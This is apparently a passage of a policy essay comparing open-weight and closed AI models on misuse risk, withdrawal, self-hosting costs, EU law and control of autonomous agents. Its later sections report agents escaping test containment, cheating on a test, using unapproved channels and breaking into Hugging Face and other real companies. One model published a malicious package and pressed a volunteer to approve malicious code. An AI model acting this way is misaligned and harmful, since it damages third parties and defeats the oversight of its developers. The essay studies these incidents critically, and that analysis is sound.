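Kapoor and colleagues proposed a sequence of steps for assessing how much risk an open model adds. An analyst names the threat, estimates the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, asks how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions. In 2024 they found that research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, was too limited to show how much risk open models added.

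How much GLM-5.3 added to what attackers could do depends heavily on which models it is compared with. It added little to what was possible with all existing models, because Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, could already do similar things when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. But criminals couldn't download Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had restricted access to it. They could download GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. According to Vonk, Anthropic ran 100 tasks in which a model had to take full control of an open-source program. GLM-5.2 succeeded in none of them, GLM-5.3 in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, so GLM-5.3 was a real addition for attackers without special access.

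Comparing a model with those already available is the better way to judge misuse, since an attacker gains nothing from a model they can't use. Inkling could pass this comparison when GLM-5.3 might not have, because Inkling was roughly level with other downloadable models, while GLM-5.3 led them in hacking. Even a model no more capable than its rivals can add some risk if it is cheaper or easier to run. Thinking Machines says it considered this, along with Inkling's ability to handle images and sound.

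Bengio and colleagues warn that total risk can still rise if each release is compared only with the previous one. A regulator could limit this by also comparing each release with the models available at a fixed date, such as the start of 2025.

### How long defenders have

Defenders can use the gap between closed and open-weight models to prepare, so its length matters.

AISI measured the gap in hacking ability in two ways. It gave models 70 short tasks, some of which a data analyst could do and some of which need an expert with ten years' experience. It also had them attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

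| Who measured it | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, several tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, cited by Vonk | GLM-5.3 | Best US models of the time | About 4 months |
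| Barry, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier on Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates agree fairly well, considering how differently the testers worked. AISI treats results from its simulated network as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks, because it had fewer such networks to test on. A model can also get stuck in a simulated network because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

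Scores on a single benchmark can differ much more. On ExploitBench, a test that uses flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, CAISI gave GLM-5.3 61.1% and the best American model 100%. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, or about 12%, and Mythos Preview in 56. GLM-5.3 therefore looks far behind in CAISI's results but almost level in Anthropic's. Vonk explains that CAISI took the best of three attempts per task and gave credit for partial success, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. They also compared GLM-5.3 with different American models, so the results don't contradict each other.

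Kimi K3 shows how quickly open-weight models improved over the summer. In a joint test, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the simulated attack "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. However, the simulation has no active defenders, and setting off an alarm has no consequences.

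Price also affects what an attacker can do. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run on the network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $85 with either of the two Claude models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was clearly worse at this task, but an attacker who wants to try a simple intrusion on many targets might prefer about 70 runs with it to one run with a Claude model for the same money.

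In CAISI's ability tests and the joint test of Kimi K3, American closed models ran without the filters and monitoring that ordinary customers face. Testers do this to measure the most that a model can do. A four-month lag therefore doesn't describe what an anonymous criminal can get. An open-weight model may already be the most useful hacking model for someone who can't get past a provider's safeguards.

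### What criminals have done with closed models

A provider's safeguards don't prevent all misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They included hacking, fraud, propaganda and systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. The people behind them ranged from suspected state agencies to lone individuals. A few of the hacking cases show how far they got before Anthropic acted:

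- A Russian-speaking group, whose methods match those of a known state espionage group, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its software could detect when security products recognised its malware and then rebuild the malware automatically.
- Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations and searched for unknown flaws in security products around the clock.
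- Criminals suspected of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records.
- One French-speaking activist targeted European political parties and media, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

Anthropic banned accounts, changed its safeguards and, where it thought this appropriate, passed information to the authorities and other companies. By then the thieves already had the payment card records. In cases like this, monitoring limited what the attackers could do next and helped others prepare, but it didn't prevent the first theft.

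Attackers can also hide behind other customers by using stolen API keys, the passwords that let a company's software use its account with a provider. One of the ShinyHunters associates used a stolen key for about three weeks, and the activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The attacker gets free computing, and the provider's records initially show the key's owner as the user.

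The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models, and says safeguards greatly reduce what those models can do in this area. One group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed every time. These findings are encouraging, but Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects, and it had fewer months to find misuse of the newer models.

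In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe argues that attackers who use AI through a provider take a risk even if they succeed, because the provider keeps a record of their requests. Defenders may later learn their methods, targets and aims from it. Saxe thinks this risk had kept many of them from making full use of AI agents. With GLM-5.2, they could run a capable agent on eight H200 chips "in a warehouse somewhere" and leave no record with a provider.

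Anthropic's cases support the first part of this. Its investigators could describe the attackers' tools, working methods and online nicknames because so much of the work had passed through Claude. There is less evidence that the risk of exposure deterred many attackers. The spies and criminals in these cases used a hosted model anyway, and Saxe gives no estimate of how many stayed away. Running a large model privately also takes money and skill. A reader who replied to Saxe's article suggested this was one reason criminals hadn't taken up DeepSeek's models in large numbers, and added that renting them from a hosting company brings back the risk of monitoring.

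Saxe wants defenders and the companies that make their tools to get the best closed models quickly, even if some attackers get access too, because attackers will have capable agents whatever happens to the next model. Saxe doesn't conclude that governments should restrict open weights. One company had already used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in, and Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. But they think its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do.

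### Why misuse of open models is undercounted

Closed models look more dangerous than open ones if we count published cases of misuse. Anthropic has described many operations that used Claude. Blanco (2026), on the blog of the hosting company Donweb, reports that, according to Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published its weights. Blanco says Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

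Comparing recorded misuse of open and closed models is misleading because someone has to observe misuse before anyone can count it. If a criminal uses Claude, Anthropic has the requests and may recognise them as misuse. If the criminal runs GLM-5.3 on a private server, investigators have only what the attack left behind, such as malware or a ransom note. Such evidence rarely shows which model the criminal used, or whether they used one at all.

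The distortion can be large. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with a closed model and 100 with an open one. The closed model's provider detects 40 and publishes reports on the 10 most interesting. Investigators identify the open model in two cases, perhaps because the police seized a computer. The public record then contains five times as many attacks with the closed model, although the true numbers are equal.

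Casper and colleagues point out that the spread of open-weight models is also hard to track. Download counts help very little, since one download can serve a whole criminal group and thousands of others may go unused.

Published cases understate the misuse of closed models as well. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, which it says aren't typical, and couldn't include attackers it failed to notice. Counting published cases therefore can't show whether criminals use open-weight or closed models more. The cases do document some kinds of misuse in enough detail for others to defend against them.

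Misuse of open models is easier to see when the output itself is the harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Investigators can find and examine these images without a provider's records. The finding is good evidence that removable safeguards have led to serious harm, though it concerns image models rather than language models.

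The quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence that the model is safe. Companies can take months to discover a break-in and longer to investigate it, and they may never learn which model the attackers used. The quiet month does count against the most alarming prediction, that publishing such a model would immediately cause a wave of attacks too large to miss. To learn more, researchers would need seized computers, reports from victims, or records from companies that rent out open-weight models. Those companies' records would cover only attackers who rent, and the most careful attackers have good reason not to.

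## Who can correct, switch off or withdraw a model

A company that can withdraw a faulty model from everyone can also withdraw a good one that people depend on. OpenAI did both with GPT-4o. In April 2025 it removed a version that flattered users, and in February 2026 it retired the model from ChatGPT despite users' protests.

### How OpenAI withdrew a flattering update

OpenAI began sending an update to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model tried too hard to please users, flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

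About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. They got the repair without doing anything, but they hadn't chosen the update. OpenAI hadn't proactively announced it, because it expected the change to be subtle.

OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The update did well on the standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no flattery test in its launch process and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

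Casper and colleagues contrast this rollback with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI had found the same flattery in that model, it could have published a better version but could not have recalled the copies people already had. Other people also republish weights. For example, the Hugging Face page *Inkling* is a mirror of Thinking Machines' model, run by someone with no connection to the company.

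A developer that publishes weights therefore has to find serious faults before release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports tests of versions deliberately made dangerous, covering biological, chemical and cyber risks. The fault in GPT-4o was of a different kind and became obvious only after millions of people had used the model for a few days.

### The order that switched off Fable 5

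In June 2026, an American government order led Anthropic to disable its two strongest models for every customer in the world. The main dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
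| 26 June | The department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the restrictions |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 worldwide |

The order, a letter from commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, barred Anthropic from giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

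Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order that took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended access to the model for Americans too. Its other models stayed available.

Officials gave their reasons to journalists. One told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or got past its safeguards. The official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official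 blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

The administration and Anthropic also disagreed about the danger. Administration officials told Fox Business that researchers at Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock Fable 5's full hacking abilities. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up only a few vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same ones. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's account is more detailed, but the company had a product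 at stake.

If Anthropic is right, the order removed a model, but the ability that had caused the alarm was still available elsewhere. A letter to an American company could not switch off the copies of Kimi that people had already downloaded.

### What it took to get the models back

The first letter easing the restrictions covered only Mythos 5. The approved list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

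He lifted the remaining restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

The service customers got back was slightly different. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless coding requests than before and passed them to the older Opus 4.8. A software team that had tested Fable 5 on 11 June would have needed to test it again on 1 July.

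Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to. The bureau had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. S&P Global (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out a transparent and fair process.

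Supporters of closed models argue that an authority needs an identifiable company it can hold to account, and here the government stopped a model within hours. But the company's customers had no say in the decision and received no notice. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government had shown it was willing to remove America's best models "arbitrarily and abruptly" from all foreign use. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

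### Ordinary retirement

Customers usually lose a model because the provider retires it. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) lists the notice periods that providers promise. Anthropic gives at least 60 days for publicly released models. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models, but as little as two weeks for previews.

Kim searched public code on GitHub for changes that moved software off retired models. An estimated 82% came after the model's shutdown date. Longer notice seems to help. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89% of the changes came late, compared with 13% after OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close an older interface, the Assistants API. Moving off that interface required more rewriting, which may also have encouraged people to plan. A late change doesn't always mean that something broke, since only 40% of the genuine late changes were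 clearly repairs to working products. Public code also may not represent how a hospital or ministry behaves.

Some of the failures were hard to notice. One program for identifying dog breeds kept running after its model was no longer available and answered "Golden Retriever" every time. If a benefits office's software handled the error similarly, it could give every claimant the same recommendation until somebody became suspicious.

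People can also depend on a model's manner. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied 61,846 posts from a campaign to save GPT-4o. Some users valued, among other things, a relationship built up over long use, though posts under a campaign hashtag can't show how many users felt this way. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it after users objected. In September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI then retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. The company had presented GPT-5's lower rate of "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as an improvement over GPT-4o, and it may have been right, but users had no way to overrule it.

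Retirement also makes it harder to check old results. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the model's confirmed retirement date fell within two years of the paper's publication. A third of the papers citing Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

### A benefits office with three options

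Suppose a public office uses a model to read benefit applicants' payslips and recommend whether to grant each claim, and a caseworker makes the decision. The office could use a closed model through an API, fine-tune one through an API, or run an open-weight model on its own computers.

| Power | Closed API | Fine-tuning API | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | The answers, and sometimes the probabilities behind them | The same, plus the examples the office used for training | Also the weights and internal activity, but the training data only if the developer published it |
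| Change | The instructions and the surrounding software | Also the model's behaviour, within the provider's rules | Any training the office can afford |
| Stop | The office can stop using it, and so can the provider or the provider's government | The same | The office, or an authority with power over the office |
| Keep | Until the provider alters or retires the model | Usually until the provider retires the original model | As long as the office has the files and suitable computers |

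Suppose staff discover that the model treats one unusually good month as a person's normal income, so it recommends refusing people who work irregular hours. With any of the three options, the office can stop using the model's recommendations that same afternoon and have caseworkers read the payslips themselves. This requires enough caseworkers who still know how to do the job, but not access to the weights.

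The options differ more in how the office can repair the fault. With the closed API, the office can rewrite its instructions, report the problem and wait for the provider to fix it. With the fine-tuning API or its own copy, the office can train the model on corrected cases, but it has to check that the training fixed the fault without causing others. An office that runs its own copy also has to keep track of faults that other people find, because nobody will install the corrections for it.

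Eighteen months later, a woman appeals against a refusal, and the tribunal asks whether the fault affected her. An office that kept the old weights and software can rerun her claim with her average income in place of her best month's income. An office that used a closed model can do this only if the provider still offers the same version. Otherwise it has only the records it saved at the time, which could show what the model recommended but not what it would have recommended with a different income figure.

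When a provider retires a model, the fine-tuning API can leave the office worse off than the plain API. In Kim's study, programs that only sent prompts needed a median of 6 new lines of code to move to another model, while those with a fine-tuned model needed 693, because the training no longer applied. The 693 figure comes from only 62 cases. Some services reduce this risk. Sacra's *Thinking Machines monetizes open weights* reports that Tinker's customers can download their trained versions. If the original model is open-weight, the office could then run it and the trained version elsewhere.

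### What self-hosting would cost

Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* lists one version of the 975-billion-weight Inkling that stores each weight in 16 bits and another that uses 4 bits. A byte is 8 bits, so the weights need:

975 billion × 2 bytes = 1,950 GB at 16 bits

975 billion × 0.5 bytes ≈ 488 GB at 4 bits

As Raschka notes, the model uses only 41 billion of its weights for each token. This reduces the computation required, but not the memory, because the next token may need different weights.

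Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory. GPU Cost's *NVIDIA H200 rental price per hour* found prices starting at about $3.44 an hour for each chip in June 2026. The weights alone would fill 14 chips at 16 bits or 4 at 4 bits. The software also needs memory for the documents it is reading, so the office would need a few more than that. If the office rents whole servers of eight chips, the cost is:

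| Version | Chips for the weights alone | Chips in whole servers | Cost per hour | Cost per year, running constantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 14 | 16 | $55 | $482,000 |
| 4-bit | 4 | 8 | $28 | $241,000 |

Large cloud companies charge more, between $6.88 and $14.24 per chip-hour for September 2026 according to IntuitionLabs, which would at least double these totals. An office could rent the smaller set-up for ten hours each working day, at about $72,000 a year, if the chips were available every morning.

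A newer chip, the B200, has 192 GB of memory, so four could hold the 4-bit version with enough left over to run it. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* put the median rental price for the newest group of chips at $5.45 an hour in November 2026, or about $191,000 a year for four. The B200 may cost more, because the group also includes a cheaper card with much less memory. Prices can also rise quickly. Tunguz (2026) reported that the price of renting a B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks that spring. An office that rents its chips may no longer be able to afford to run the model, even though it still has a copy.

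Buying a server removes that risk. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate of $320,000 to $420,000 for a server with eight H200s, about the cost of renting one constantly for 16 to 21 months. The office would still have to pay for electricity, engineers, security and probably a second server in case the first failed. It should also test the 4-bit version separately, since storing the weights less precisely can change some answers.

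A national agency could afford these sums more easily than a town council, which would probably choose a much smaller model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that open weights are the most governable option for a government that can pay, because no supplier can withdraw them. This is a good argument about the government's own copy, but it does not show that copies held by others are governable.

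### Renting an open-weight model from a host

The office could avoid buying or managing chips by paying a hosting company to run Inkling, but the host could then change or withdraw the service, just as a closed provider could. Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026. Doubleword's *Inkling-NVFP4* shows that this host retired its 4-bit version on 30 October and suggested a different model. Customers could use that version for about three months at most, much less time than GPT-4o was available. But unlike GPT-4o's users, they could take the same weights to another host.

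A host can also change what it serves without telling anyone, for example by compressing the weights to save money or installing new software. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that such changes can make a model less accurate or more likely to refuse requests it used to accept, even though its name and version number stay the same.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect these changes. Every hour, a program sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the program compared the averages of successive sets of 24 readings and flagged only unusually large differences.

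Researchers monitored 189 services from ten companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. A large share was expected because most of the services came from companies that specialise in hosting such models, but those hosts also had a higher rate of suspected changes. They had about one per service per year, while OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had about one per service every four years. The method can't tell a new model from new hardware, and no company confirmed a specific change. Two hosts declined to give details, and one of them said it made changes regularly.

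An office that rents an open-weight model has the right to move it to another host, and should therefore store its own copy of the weights and find a second host before it needs one. Without regular checks, it may not notice when it needs to move, so it could also send the service the same hundred old claims every week and compare the answers with those from the version it approved. Chauvin and colleagues' check would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but it needs probabilities that only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter returned.

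### What EU law will require of the office

The European Union's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. A tool that recommends refusing a claim would almost certainly fall into this category, though one that only sorts incoming post might not.

The Act's duties for such systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses like benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

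From December 2027, the office must have the system overseen by people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system's performance, tell claimants that it uses the system and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the office has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the regulator. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override a recommendation and stop it.

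None of these duties requires open weights. A caseworker can overrule a closed model as easily as a downloaded one. The Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but not high-risk ones, so choosing Inkling wouldn't excuse the office from these duties. The office's duties depend more on who builds the system. If the office turns a general-purpose model into a benefits tool itself, it will probably take on the supplier's duties as well, whether it started from downloaded weights or a closed API.

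Holding the weights could still make compliance easier, because the model that staff tested stays the same until they change it. With a hosted model, the office would need a contract requiring the provider to give notice of changes and enough time for staff to repeat their tests. The office should also keep its logs for longer than the Act's six-month minimum, so that they are still available when the woman's appeal comes up after eighteen months.

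## How well people control open and closed models that act on their own

In the benefits office, a caseworker decides every claim, so a bad recommendation does no harm until somebody accepts it. An agent acts before anyone reviews its decision, so people can stop it only if they notice what it is doing. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's closed models broke into another company's systems during a test, and OpenAI took nine days to find out. Keeping the weights private therefore doesn't guarantee that a developer controls its agents. Users who run agents on downloaded weights have no such guarantee either, although there is much less evidence about those agents.

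### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system that carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. The system gained access to several of the company's internal computer clusters, a limited set of private datasets and some credentials. Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring detected the intrusion. The company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. It could not tell which model the system used.

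Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstruct what had happened. Staff first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

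Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack, but adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its programme that gives known defenders more freedom. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued in a post quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) that defenders may need access within minutes, which a vetted application programme can't provide. Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

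On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the intruder had come from its own laboratory. The company had been testing how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks, and had reduced their safeguards against hacking to measure their full ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet, but containment failed and the agents went looking for the test's answers on Hugging Face.

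According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating. They had read about the test online and wrongly concluded that the answer alone wouldn't be enough to pass, so they went on to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI also let three outside researchers, including one from Redwood Research, work at the company for a total of six days. Their investigation was for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 had exchanged messages and files through a channel OpenAI hadn't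 approved. Some agents refused to take part after reading the messages, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

### Missed chances to stop the agents

OpenAI had the weights, the computers and the authority to stop the test at any time. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using the unapproved channel and other agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in OpenAI's research systems. The security team repaired the damage and let the tests resume, but the leaders of the response didn't know about the channel or understand its significance. The agents broke into Hugging Face within a week.

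OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face published its account. The next day, OpenAI connected the activity to the events in that account and told Hugging Face.

The agents also lacked most of the protections that OpenAI uses with customers. When the company repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it hadn't extended this monitoring to the hacking tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

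These findings matter for open-weight agents too, because the owner of a downloaded model starts without a provider's monitoring, in much the same position as OpenAI's testers. The large improvement under ChatGPT's normal conditions suggests that instructions and surrounding software can do a lot to keep an agent within its task. The owner can add both, but has to know how and remember to do it.

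### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth in August. In every case, it had asked a model to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target and told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment, built by an outside company, connected to the internet.

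- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but carried on and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
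- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. This may have been luck. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the same attack, it usually kept going.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models often treated the internet as part of a simulation in their written reasoning. It withdrew that explanation in September. Its new assessment found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly pursued the task even when somebody might get hurt. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which is still far too often for an agent with real access.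 Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

Security experts in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) instead blamed preventable weaknesses in human-built test environments. Both explanations can be true, since a properly sealed environment would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, and so would a model that stopped at the first good evidence that its target was real.

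Outside testers have had the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during its own hacking tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In one case, Mythos 5 created fake online identities and pressed a volunteer on a real open-source project to approve malicious code. Scientific American reports that the institute noticed unusual network traffic and that the volunteer rejected the code. The last safeguard was a person who was free to refuse and had no connection to the developer or the test.

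### What the developers could do next

OpenAI's investigators could trace and shut down every copy of the research model because every copy was on the company's own computers. OpenAI's technical report says that by 23 July the company had shut down all work that used this family of models and locked away the weights. Two days later, it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it discovered that one version it had missed was still running. OpenAI took more than a week to find all the copies inside a single company, so it could not have found every copy of a model that strangers had downloaded.

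| Response | What the developers did | What would happen with a published model |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the model | OpenAI shut down every copy it could find | Each owner could halt only their own copies |
| Look for similar cases | Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work | Nobody would have everyone's records |
| Warn the victims | Both companies contacted organisations that their agents had reached | Victims would depend on the agent's owner to notice and come forward |
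| Improve later models | Both companies changed how they train models | The developer could do the same, but owners could keep the old version |
| Bring in outside investigators | Both companies made agreements with METR | Anyone could test the model, but only its owner could share records of what a copy had done |

The search for similar cases is perhaps the most valuable of these. Two of the organisations that Claude had attacked didn't know until Anthropic told them. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic found it only because it had kept the records. If the same agent had run on a private computer whose owner deleted the logs, the victims might never have found out.

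Open-weight models have an advantage in the last row, because any researcher could check without the company's permission whether the model ignores signs that a target is real.

A developer's power to halt its agents is useful only if someone is prepared to use it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Information Age reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told developers they should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, and that American lawmakers want a law requiring a kill switch. Such a law would work well for agents that run on a provider's computers, but the owner of a downloaded model could remove the switch.

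### Models that never leave the company

Keeping a dangerous model away from criminals doesn't prevent harm that the model causes by acting on its own. For example, no customer could use the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

Developers are using models that act on their own for real work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic had no plans to release but used heavily inside the company in August, alongside Mythos 5, for programming, agent work and producing data. Such an agent may have access to a company's code and computers while almost nobody outside the company knows it exists.

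Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees want the companies to keep future models for internal use only, while others want them to stop training new ones. Models become harder to control as they do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

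Mills doesn't name the sources, and the article includes no test results to show how serious the failures were. But neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back, even to its own disadvantage.

When a company uses a model only internally, customers can't misuse it, but they also can't report strange behavior, which may make dangers from the model itself harder to notice. The public has to rely on the company's staff, investigators the company has let in, and victims who notice an attack to report problems.

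### What a user gains from holding the weights

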